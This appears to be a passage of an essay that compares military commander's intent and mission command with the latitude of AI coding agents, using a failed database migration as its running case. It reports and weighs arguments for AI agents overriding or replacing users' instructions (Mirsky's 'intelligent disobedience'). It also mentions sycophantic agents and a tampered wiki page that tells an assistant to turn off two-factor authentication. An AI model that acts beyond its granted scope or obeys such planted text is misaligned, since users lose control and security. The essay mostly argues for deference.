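In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that the trouble starts with the language people use to instruct AI agents. Ordinary language evolved among people who were partly cooperating and partly competing, he says, so it was never designed for precise commands. Its words have several meanings, and speakers leave much of what they mean to the context. He borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. If Ralph is an elephant, and elephants live in Africa and have tusks, we infer that Ralph shares Africa with other elephants but has his own tusks, even though nothing in the sentences establishes that difference.

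A programming language, by contrast, gives each symbol one meaning and requires the programmer to make everything explicit. Military communication falls between the two. Armies reduce ambiguity by using standard vocabulary, fixing the format of orders and reading messages back, but still rely on shared knowledge. Freestone concludes that armies can use language models fairly safely for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but should not use them for tasks that need high trust or autonomous decisions. He would keep that restriction even if the models became as reliable as communication between people.

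Shattuck's results support part of this. The officers he studied shared a language, a profession and a doctrine, but they still often misjudged what their superiors wanted. Sometimes a battalion commander and a company commander disagreed about the meaning of a standard term such as "delay". If military training can't remove that kind of ambiguity, a casual request to a coding agent must contain plenty of it.

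But many of the failures had little to do with language. An officer who miscalculates how long a move will take, or never consults the intent statement, would make the same mistake even if every word were clear.

Precise instructions can also fail when something happens that their author did not foresee. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that guided them step by step through a problem. In 78% of cases, the technicians had to depart from the program's planned path to solve the problem correctly. The migration script is just as precise, since the computer executes its code exactly as written, but it still failed on the last table. A program runs without inferring its author's intent, so it can't misinterpret that intent or use it to handle an unforeseen situation.

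Freestone also argues that programmers' old hope of instructing computers in ordinary language never came true. That claim is now out of date, since people instruct coding agents this way every day. His worry about reliability still applies, because an agent can write excellent code for something the user didn't want.

### Commander's intent for drones

Matthew Corbett, an officer at the Army Cyber Institute, argues the opposite in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Jamming makes most drones useless by cutting the link to their operators. Corbett proposes giving drones commander's intent before launch so that they can continue without the link. He considers the key tasks the most important part of the intent for this purpose because they are the easiest to translate into instructions for a machine.

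In his example, an army unit sends drones to find enemy weapons, and the enemy jams them. Each drone falls back on its stored tasks. It visits its listed areas in order, compares its camera images with a ranked list of targets, and estimates the position of anything that matches. It then flies back towards its operator until the link returns, reports its findings, and receives new instructions.

This is a sensible design, but it gives the drone very little of the commander's intent. The unit has foreseen the jamming and written a plan for it, much like the contingency plans Shattuck and Woods describe. Suppose the unit wanted the enemy's guns found so that a convoy could use a certain road, and the drone sees that the bridge on that road has collapsed. The commander would urgently want to know, but bridges aren't on the target list. The drone would need to know the purpose of the search to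 recognise that the bridge mattered, and Corbett's scheme relies on purpose less than on any other part of intent.

Two features of the example limit the damage a misunderstanding can do. The unit can check the stored tasks before launch, while it still has contact with the drone, and the drone gathers information without attacking anything itself. Corbett thinks specific, closed tasks also help keep people involved in decisions about lethal force. He and Freestone are closer on that point than they first appear, since both limit how much the machine has to interpret alone. But other units may fire on the position the drone reports, so a mistaken identification could still kill someone.

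In a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder concluded that an intent statement alone is not enough for people and will not be enough for robots. Soldiers also rely on the rest of the order, their training and what they know about the units around them. A coding agent may have the request and the files, but it rarely has the conversation in which the team decided to use the script.

### Making intent easier to infer

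The simplest way for users to help an agent infer their intent is to give the reason for the method before the work begins. An agent told to "use the migration script, because it logs every change" knows that handwritten commands would have to log every change too.

The user can also name results they would not accept, such as a lost record or an interruption to the shop. No such list can be complete, so an agent shouldn't treat everything missing from it as permitted. The most useful limits to mention are those an outsider would not guess. Any competent agent should know that losing customer records is bad, but it has no way of knowing that the shop once froze for an hour when someone updated a table in a single step.

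Priorities matter when two things the user wants conflict. Holder describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared two kinds of intent statement. One prescribed specific actions, and the other gave priorities for choosing between actions, such as how to weigh risk and cost. People given priorities had a better shared understanding and were more adaptable. In the database case, the user could write that a complete log matters more than finishing by Monday. An agent that runs out of time could then miss the deadline rather than leave the log incomplete.

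Having the agent restate the task before it starts is good practice, but a simple restatement may not catch many misunderstandings. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had all briefed their orders back to their superiors, yet many still chose differently from those superiors when the plan failed. An agent that replies "I will update twelve tables using the migration script" has shown only that it can repeat the instruction.

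Shattuck and Woods suggest testing understanding with hypothetical situations, which would reveal more. Klein doubts that a checklist can teach people to communicate intent, and prefers exercises that let leaders find out how well others have understood them. The agent could write, "If the script fails on one table, I plan to leave that table alone, keep the other eleven and send you the error. If the backup fails, I won't start." The user might reply that the billing system can't run on a mixture of old and new tables, so one failure means reversing all twelve. Neither had mentioned this before, and without the exchange the agent would have learned it only on Monday morning.

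## Should the agent obey, ask, announce its plan or act at once?

Suppose the migration script fails on the last table and the user never said what to do in that case. The agent can obey by leaving the table alone and sending the user the error. It can ask whether to run its own commands, then wait for an answer. It can announce its plan to run them and go ahead unless the user objects. Or it can act at once and report afterwards. The last three options may lead to the same commands, but they give the user different chances to stop them.

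### The army's order of preference

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual makes urgency the main consideration. Subordinates who have time should try to tell the commander what has changed and recommend a course of action. The commander can then work out what the change means for the rest of the force and arrange support.

Subordinates must depart from their orders when they cannot reach the commander or would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting. The manual's example of initiative comes from Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and the most alarmed Germans reported them at ten times their true strength. The paratroopers could hardly obey their orders, since the places they were meant to seize were miles away,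 and they could not stop to ask.

The manual recommends a middle course between asking and acting, in which subordinates, as far as possible, announce what they intend to do and then do it "unless their commander specifically denies them permission". They should practise this routinely, before a crisis or a dead radio forces them to decide alone.

Under the manual's rule for doubtful cases, a subordinate who is unsure whether to call first or seize a fleeting opportunity should act if the action fits the commander's intent. That suits a battle, where waiting is often dangerous, but leaving a table's old structure in place overnight usually only delays the work.

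### "Unless otherwise directed"

Navies have made announcing a plan a formal part of command. An American captain who wants to act on his own judgement sends his superior a message describing the plan, marked UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed". The superior need not approve it or even reply. If he doesn't object, the captain goes ahead and keeps reporting. Americans call this command by negation, and Australians usually call it command by veto.

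*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, dates command by veto to the period from the Second World War to the 1950s. Before radar, a captain could follow a fight from the bridge and sleep a few metres away. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone could combine there, so the US Navy created a separate operations room. Aircraft and guided weapons also left less time for decisions, and no captain could stay alert and informed day and night. Captains began to let trained warfare officers make certain decisions, usually about weapons, and stepped in only to change or forbid them.

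This arrangement requires the captain to delegate authority within defined limits, usually for preplanned responses, most of which are defensive or procedural. The officer must use that authority while in the same room as the captain or on the same communication circuit. Silence counts as approval because the captain is listening. The captain also remains accountable for the result.

How much authority a captain delegates depends on the action. A warfare officer may be free to answer another warship's challenge with an authorised reply, but may have to tell the captain immediately afterwards. Captains never delegate the decision to launch a strike weapon such as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

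Suppose a coding agent posts a message at 2 a.m. saying it will rewrite the last table in five minutes unless the user objects. The wording resembles a UNODIR message, but the user is asleep, so their silence doesn't show that they agree. In effect, the agent is acting at once and leaving a note. A message counts as an announcement only if it reaches someone who is likely to read it and gives them enough time and detail to spot a problem. Announcing is safer still if the user has agreed beforehand that silence means yes.

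### Putting numbers on the choice

A small model helps to compare the options. Let obeying score 0. The agent's plan truly serves the user's intent with probability *p*, and then gains *G*. Otherwise it loses *L*. Asking costs *c*, which covers both the delay and the user's time, and the user always answers correctly. The expected values are:

- Acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- Asking: *pG* − *c*

Asking keeps the gain from a good plan and avoids the loss from a bad one, because the user rejects it and the agent goes back to obeying. Acting beats obeying when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Asking beats acting when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss that the question would prevent. Asking must also beat obeying, so *c* must be less than *pG*.

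In the database example, suppose, using invented figures, that good handwritten commands save the team 10 hours of work, while bad ones add 90 hours of finding and repairing damaged records. Acting is then better than obeying only if the agent is more than 90% sure its commands are good. If it is 95% sure, and that confidence is accurate, acting saves an average of 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 hours.

But asking is worth 9.5 hours minus the time it takes, so it is better than acting if it takes less than 4.5 hours. A message to a user at a desk takes a few minutes. The agent should therefore ask, even though it has passed the threshold for acting, and it will only see this if it compares acting with asking as well as with obeying.

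The answer changes if the user is on a night flight and the saving depends on having the table ready by eight. Waiting for a reply would lose the whole saving, so asking would be no better than obeying. Acting would then be best, provided *p* really is 0.95.

It also matters whether the team can undo the damage. If prompt notice lets them recover 80% of the loss, *L* falls from 90 to 18. The threshold for acting then drops to 0.64, acting is worth 8.6 hours, and asking is better only if it takes less than 0.9 hours. Raising the agent's accuracy from 95% to 98%, with the loss still at 90, would raise the value of acting to only 8 hours. An agent can often make a mistake easier to undo by copying the table first, though restoring the copy may erase orders that customers placed in the meantime.

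Announcing the plan falls between acting and asking. Let *q* be the chance that the user reads the notice and stops a bad plan in time. Announcing is then worth *pG* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L*, minus the small amount of time spent sending the notice and waiting. If *q* is 0.8, announcing is worth 8.6 hours before subtracting that time, the same as acting when the team can recover 80% of the loss. If the user is probably asleep and *q* is 0.1, it is worth about 5.5 hours, barely better than acting without notice.

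The model can also explain the army's rule for doubtful cases. Suppose obeying causes a loss *K*, because the enemy will overrun a company that stays where it is. The threshold for acting becomes (*L* − *K*)/(*G* + *L*). With the same *G* and *L*, a *K* of 40 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50. An officer in that position should act on a plan that is only slightly more likely to work than to fail. An agent dealing with the failing table is rarely in that position, because leaving the table alone does little damage.

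Very large losses, by contrast, raise the threshold. If a mistake would waste 9,990 hours and success would still save 10, the agent must be more than 99.9% sure. Few agents could show that they are right that often, so it makes sense for the user to reserve such decisions, as a captain reserves the decision to launch cruise missiles.

All of this depends on *p* being accurate. If the agent believes *p* is 0.95 but it is really 0.85, acting with a loss of 90 is worth 8.5 − 13.5 = −5, so the team loses five hours on average when the agent expected to save them five.

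| Case | Obey | Act at once | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.95, loss of 90 | 0 | 5 | 9.5 − *c* |
| *p* = 0.95, loss of 18 | 0 | 8.6 | 9.5 − *c* |
| *p* = 0.85, loss of 90 | 0 | −5 | 8.5 − *c* |
| *p* = 0.85, loss of 18 | 0 | 5.8 | 8.5 − *c* |

An overconfident agent does much less harm when the team can recover most of the loss. Asking is still worthwhile in both rows where *p* is 0.85, as long as it takes little time or effort.

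### Why the agent is probably too sure

An agent whose estimates are accurate on average can still be overconfident every time it deviates from the stated method. Suppose each of its plans has an 85% chance of serving the user's intent, and it estimates 95% half the time and 75% the other half, which averages to 85%. If it needs an estimate of at least 90% to deviate, it will do so only when its estimate is ten points too high. It obeys when it estimates 75%, so its underestimates never offset its overestimates when it deviates.

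Decision analysts call a closely related problem the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest will tend to pick one they have overestimated. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who picks it can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

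A coding agent does this when it thinks of several ways to change the table by hand and proposes the one that looks best. The more ways it considers, the more it is likely to overestimate the one it picks, even though considering alternatives is otherwise good practice.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker combines each new estimate with what was already known about similar options, which moves extreme estimates back towards the usual result. An agent that knows its handwritten fixes work 85% of the time should lower an estimate of 95%, and should lower it further if its past estimates have been unreliable. In the example with two estimates, the true chance is always 85%, so the agent should ignore the variation. This method requires a record of earlier estimates and of whether users accepted the results.

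The problem gets worse when several agents can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of an initiative that any of them could carry out alone. If the initiative is harmful, a single member who badly overestimates its value can make it happen. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and a landowner called Thomas Austin did so in 1859.

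Suppose four agents have access to the last table, and a handwritten fix would do moderate harm, with a true value of −1. If each agent's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of one, each agent has a 16% chance of thinking the fix worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten agents, it is over 80%.

The calculation assumes that the agents make independent errors. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same errors, so the chance would rise more slowly. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% however many copies there were.

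Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their information or vote. Without communicating, each can require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. When the true values of initiatives centre on zero and vary as much as the errors in the agents' estimates, the best threshold rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The group can also let one member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as by height. The others can still disagree privately, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". This is close to Raz's account of what an order excludes.

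The argument has critics. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* contends that people mistakenly treat the curse as a flaw that affects agents as such. That is fair, since an agent that takes the others into account can avoid much of the harm, as Bostrom and colleagues accept. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that, historically, people who acted without general consent produced much progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not favour conformity. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that encouraging people to act alone did them good.

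The historical objection is weaker when an agent has a user to consult. The curse arises because nobody in the group can make the final decision, but a user who delegates a task normally still can. The objection would matter more if developers trained agents to be so cautious that they rarely proposed anything, because lowering the agents' estimates further would then make them less useful without making them much safer.

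### When should a principal hand over the decision?

Economists have studied a similar choice inside firms, where a manager can keep a decision or give it to a subordinate who may know more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager who knows little about a project will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager keeps the right to decide.

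In their model, the principal and the agent each try to find out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth only a fraction *α* of that on average. If the principal keeps formal authority, the expected benefit to the principal, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is

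*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A principal who keeps authority chooses the best project if informed, and otherwise accepts the agent's suggestion if the agent has one. Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.8, *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6. Keeping authority is worth 30 + 33.6 = 63.6. If the principal hands over authority, an informed agent picks its own favourite, and the principal's knowledge matters only when the agent is uninformed. That is worth 48 + 12 = 60, so the principal should keep authority.

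But the agent may work harder once nobody can overrule it. If handing over authority raises *e* to 0.8, delegating is worth 64 + 6 = 70, and the principal should do it. Aghion and Tirole call this extra effort "initiative". To get it, the principal gives up control over which project goes ahead.

The initiative argument seems weaker for software. A manager's assistant may not bother to research a proposal that the manager will probably reject, but a coding agent has no obvious reason to study the failed table less carefully because the user might reject its proposal.

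Aghion and Tirole argue that overload and urgency both move real authority to the subordinate, even if the principal keeps the right to decide. Similarly, a user who supervises ten agents may approve every request without reading it. Asking is then worse than acting at once, because it prevents no losses and takes up the user's time. It also leaves the user wrongly believing that someone has checked the plan.

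Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for information. The principal should delegate as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent that wants a slightly different outcome has reason to slant its report, so the principal cannot fully rely on it and loses useful information. That loss can be worse for the principal than letting the agent choose.

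Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result concerns an agent that knows more than the principal and wants something different, so it is weak evidence against command by negation. A captain and a warfare officer mostly want the same thing, and the captain uses the veto to catch mistakes, sometimes with information that the officer lacks.

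The user's decision about the last table is closer to a yes or no. *Accept or Reject* models such decisions and finds that an uninformed principal gets the same outcome by asking for advice as by delegating. The agent recommends the good projects and some bad ones, and the principal still does best to accept because they can't tell them apart. The more biased the agent is, the more bad projects the principal accepts.

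Users usually know why they chose the script. The agent may know more about the table, but it is guessing at the user's reason, so its question should draw out what the user knows. "May I fix this table by hand?" invites an automatic yes. It is better to ask, "My commands won't appear in the script's log. Does anyone need that log?", because this gives the user a reason to think before answering.

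### A robot that learns from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known formal argument against complete obedience and a warning about acting on it. In each round of the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome. The person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, but the robot has to infer this from the orders.

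The person also makes mistakes. They give each order with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the true value of the ordered action. They almost always order the best action when *β* is close to zero, and their orders become close to random when *β* is very large.

The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person cares about, then picks the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, because obeying is one of the actions it can choose and it departs from the order only when it expects another action to be better. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake.

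Over time, the robot comes to follow an order only when it is the best action. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. But the robot also learns more slowly from a person who makes more mistakes, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that lacked features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they should have, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

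The point about missing features is the most relevant to the failing table. Suppose the agent thinks the user cares only about speed and a correct structure, when the user also needs a log. The instruction to use the script will look like a mistake, and the agent will feel justified in correcting it. An agent that finds an instruction pointless should suspect it has missed something the user cares about. The user's decision to name the script at all is evidence that should lower *p*.

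Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test whether its model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period, such as the first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If its model is complete and its estimation method is suitable, the two actions will nearly always match. If they often differ, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

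"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Its model omits some things that matter for a coding agent. The robot learns only from orders and cannot ask for the reason behind one, though a single question might supply the missing feature. In the simplified version that the paper mostly analyses, each round is independent, so the analysis does not cover lasting damage such as the loss of customer records.

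### Costs the model leaves out

The figures for the database include only the team's hours, but customers may also lose orders or find strangers' addresses in their accounts. If their losses are equivalent to another 100 hours, *L* rises to 190, and acting at 95% confidence has no net benefit on average. Asking the user doesn't fully solve this, because the user may accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

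The model also includes only one agent and one user. It leaves out the colleague who later runs the repaired script on the same table, and any other agent that reacts to the same failure, like the two companies that both head for Hill 102. Asking or announcing helps them only if the message also reaches the people and agents whose work depends on the table.

Loss of trust is harder to measure in hours. A user who discovers an unapproved change may start checking every step, even if the change worked. If each surprise leads to five hours of extra checking, that cancels the whole benefit of acting in the original example. An agent can also ask too often, since a user who gets forty questions a day will probably stop reading them.

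## Should an AI agent have as much latitude as an officer?

A captain learns from his army's manuals how far he may depart from an order, and an AI agent gets similar guidance from the company that trains it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how they want their models to behave, and neither allows nearly as much freedom as the German regulations of 1906 gave officers.

### What the developers tell their models

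Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Two passages apply to the failing table. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user has chosen an approach that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then do the work the user's way.

An agent that read the database request too literally might run the script once, see it fail and report that it had done as it was told, while one that read it too liberally might redesign the tables. The passage about the user's chosen approach deals with disagreement, and its answer is close to Raz's view of an order. Neither passage quite covers an approach that fails halfway, because the agent is then no longer disagreeing with the user. Both expected the script to work.

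OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models whose actions have larger consequences must understand what people intend, as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can handle situations the instructions never mention. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's idea of what someone wants.

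The rules have probably changed less than the headings, although this sounds like a move towards commander's intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model or the reader what to do in a hard case.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. They could think about a user's long-term goals, but should never pursue a goal in ways that the instructions did not state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach that person but must not message them itself.

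Under the same version, if an instruction seems at odds with what the user appears to want, or the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. OpenAI's model is meant to have less latitude here than a German officer, who could act on his own plan if he reached a similar conclusion with a dead radio and no time to spare.

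OpenAI also required the user and the agent to share an understanding of how far the agent may act alone, which it called the scope of autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this rule to September 2025 and compare the agent to a consultant whose client has agreed to a list of tasks. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, how much money, time and data access it may use, and when it must pause. A product's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers, suggests a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm the plan.

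Inside the scope, the agent doesn't need to ask about every step. OpenAI accepted that this would often be impractical, and warned that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Outside the scope, the agent has no discretion, even if it thinks an action would be in the user's best interest. OpenAI wrote that "no exceptions apply". An agent that sees a much better result just beyond its limits should tell the user and seek approval, whereas American doctrine might let a captain act on such an opportunity.

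A scope that named the script as the only permitted tool would rule out handwritten commands. OpenAI suggested recording each scope with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that software could enforce it. But a user who types one sentence has only implicitly agreed to a scope, and the agent has to infer its limits from a sentence that doesn't make them clear.

The rule on side effects applies even to actions within the scope. The agent should disturb as little as possible and prefer steps that it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing). Suppose a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the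 emails instead of deleting them. The assistant proposes a safer method than the one the user named, but waits for the user to accept it.

Under both companies' documents, an agent should look for the purpose behind an instruction and may object to the method, but having a better idea does not by itself give it permission to act on that idea. Both companies admit that their models do not always follow these policies.

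### The case for disobedience

Some researchers think obedience of this kind wastes much of what an AI agent could contribute, because an agent that always complies adds nothing when it knows more than the person instructing it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts with the example of guide dogs. A guide dog told to go forward when a car is coming refuses to move, because trainers have taught it to put the handler's safety above the command. Mirsky calls this intelligent disobedience and wants artificial teammates to be capable of it.

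Mirsky builds on a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. In the database case, the agent would keep a standing goal in mind, such as protecting customer data. It would work out the user's immediate goal, the new structure, and then the user's plan for getting there. It would check whether the plan fits both goals. If not, the agent would *mediate*, which can mean asking a question, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command. OpenAI's rules already allow the first two, so the dispute is about the override.

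How an agent might disobey depends on how much autonomy it has. Mirsky describes autonomy on a six-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | An example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm repeats fixed movements | None, though a faulty motor may look like disobedience |
| 1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
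| 2: occasional | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to continue because a small animal is in the way |
| 3: limited | A surgical robot closes a wound but hands difficult decisions to the surgeon | It pauses the surgeon's own stitching because it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: full, within constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence | It leaves the fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire |
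| 5: full | A farming system makes all the decisions about crops | It switches the farm to a plant outside its original mission |

The scale ranks agents by independence, which is a poor guide to how much of the user's plan they replace when they disobey. The vacuum and the surgical robot only stop something. The grammar checker, one level below the vacuum, changes a legal text after its author has refused the change. That is unsanctioned substitution even if the grammar is better, since lawyers sometimes want an odd phrase left exactly as it is. It also conflicts with Mirsky's description of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction.

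Mirsky finds level 3 disobedience mainly in vehicles that can override a driver or pilot. She thinks this is because navigation has clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable real-time sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health have complicated goals and slow or sparse feedback, so overriding someone there is riskier. A database migration resembles both navigation and these fields in some ways. The agent learns within seconds whether the last table has the right structure, but it may never learn that a colleague needed the log.

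Mirsky proposes several limits. Researchers should start with settings in which the agent and the people share all their objectives. They should define clearly where the agent may act alone, and study its behavior in controlled environments first. Human designers should keep final control over the thresholds at which the agent overrides someone. Mirsky also wants a second layer of safeguards around disobedience itself. People already trick language models with invented scenarios, and someone who persuades an agent that disobeying is right may be able to get it to break its own safety rules.

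These are sensible limits for a research programme, but starting with fully shared objectives sets aside much of the difficulty, because an agent can share every objective it knows about and still not know about the log. Leaving the thresholds to designers is also a problem. A person who takes a guide dog knows that it may refuse a command and wants it to, but someone who installs a coding agent may not know that its designers have allowed it to overrule its user.

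### Stopping is a smaller step than substituting

When a guide dog refuses to cross, it needs to know only that a car is coming. The handler is still on the kerb and can listen for traffic, ask a passer-by or try again in a minute. To lead the handler to a different pharmacy, the dog would need to know why the handler chose the original one, perhaps because a prescription is waiting there. Pulling the handler around an obstacle, which Mirsky places at level 3, falls in between. The dog takes control of the route, but only for a few steps, and the handler notices at once.

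A coding agent that stops a script because it is erasing customers' addresses has to recognise only one fact, like a guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb into traffic. To replace the script, the agent would need to know everything the user was relying on the script to do.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose an agent stops ten scripts that look dangerous and is wrong about nine of them. If each false alarm wastes a quarter of an hour and the one correct stop prevents 90 hours of repairs, the team loses 2.25 hours and saves 90. So an agent that is right one time in ten can still be useful if it only stops scripts. If it wrote its own commands instead, it would have to be right more than nine times in ten, as in the database example.

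OpenAI's October 2025 Spec contains a clear case of justified refusal. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page so that it says to turn off two-factor authentication (the second proof of identity at login) and give outside accounts administrator rights. Following these instructions would undermine the security they are supposed to provide. In the response OpenAI approves, the assistant points out the suspicious steps and asks the user to confirm them before it changes anything, rather than writing its own security policy.

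OpenAI draws a similar line on questions of right and wrong. Its models may refuse certain requests and push back on others, but they may not make enforcing law or morality a goal, for example by deciding to report a user to the authorities. For much the same reason, an army treats a soldier who refuses an unlawful order differently from one who arrests the general.

Stopping is not always the safe choice, though. A half-converted database may be worse than the old one or the new one, and a robot that pauses in the middle of an operation leaves a wound open. In such cases the agent needs to have prepared a way back to a safe state. OpenAI asked its models to prepare this way before any irreversible step, in case the plan failed or someone shut the system down. Refusals can also become a nuisance, just as a guide dog that balked at every crossing would prevent its handler from going out.

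### What armies assume about an officer

Most people can accept an agent that stops. It is harder to accept one that acts like the officer who leaves a ruined bridge and secures a ford, because he has replaced part of his superior's plan with his own. Armies allow this only because they assume a lot about the officer.

Armies that give an officer latitude assume he is competent, and they check, as the German army does with its battalion examination. Coding agents face far more tests than any captain, because a developer can run the same failing migration a thousand times with small changes, while an army can't put a captain back in the same situation. This testing could eventually give agents a stronger claim to latitude than officers have. But such tests, like METR's, mostly score the result, and the claim to latitude depends on whether the agent understood the reason for the method.

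Trust is harder to build with a model than with a captain. A battalion commander knows which of his captains are rash and which need a push. A user may get to know a model's habits just as well, then lose the model at about two weeks' notice, as happened with GPT-4o in early 2026. In March, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to its successors. A model can also change while keeping its name. In January, an update unintentionally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its extended setting, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February.

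Shattuck's results suggest that familiarity does little to improve a subordinate's grasp of intent, but trust also depends on how well the superior knows the subordinate. A colonel who would let one captain improvise may supervise another closely, and a user with a new model can't yet tell whether to trust it to improvise.

Officers also share training and vocabulary with their commanders. An agent has something similar, because it knows general software engineering practice at least as well as most engineers. It knows much less about local habits, such as who reads the log on Tuesdays. OpenAI's new guidance on memories and earlier conversations may help with that, if the user has mentioned those habits before.

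The largest gap between an officer and an AI agent is accountability. German doctrine leaves an officer who departs from his mission fully responsible for the decision, and knowing he will have to answer for it gives him a reason to drop a weak deviation. An AI agent has no command or pension to lose, so the responsibility has to fall on people or companies. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. If an agent's handwritten commands wipe a database table, the user can blame the company that built the coding tool. That company can blame the one that trained the model, which can reply that the user gave the agent permission to write to the database.

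Mirsky accepts that responsibility becomes harder to assign as agents gain discretion, and cites legal scholars who think the law will need new terms for it. A developer confident in its agent's judgement could agree in advance to pay for any damage the agent causes. Unless a developer does, the user usually bears the loss, such as a missing table, which is a good reason to let the user decide how much latitude the agent gets.

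Personal accountability does not always improve decisions. The prospect of a court-martial made officers reluctant to refuse even a suicidal turn, and Clark's concern for his army's reputation drew him towards Rome. An agent has no career to advance, but its training can give it a different bias. Mirsky recalls a version of ChatGPT that agreed with people so readily that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it annoying. An agent with a similar tendency might write its own commands because a finished migration pleases the user more than an error message.

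The German rules also assume a superior who is out of reach, whereas the user of a coding agent is often one message away.

A captain who misreads an order does so once, in one place, but copies of a model tend to misread the same thing wherever they encounter it. Suppose 300 teams have scripts that stop on purpose when they find unpaid invoices. If each team relies on a different engineer, and engineers mistake one deliberate stop in ten for a bug, about 30 teams will end up with damaged records, spread over many months. Now suppose all 300 teams use one model that is equally accurate overall, but it recognizes nine kinds of deliberate stop every time and always mistakes this kind for a bug. All 300 teams could end up with damaged records, perhaps within weeks of the model's release.

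On average, the model does no more damage than the engineers, because the nine other kinds of stop cause no trouble. But its damage happens all at once, and a text that tricks one copy into disobeying will probably trick the others too. However, the developer can correct the error for all 300 teams with a single update, while an army has to retrain its captains one by one.

### Where the case for latitude is stronger

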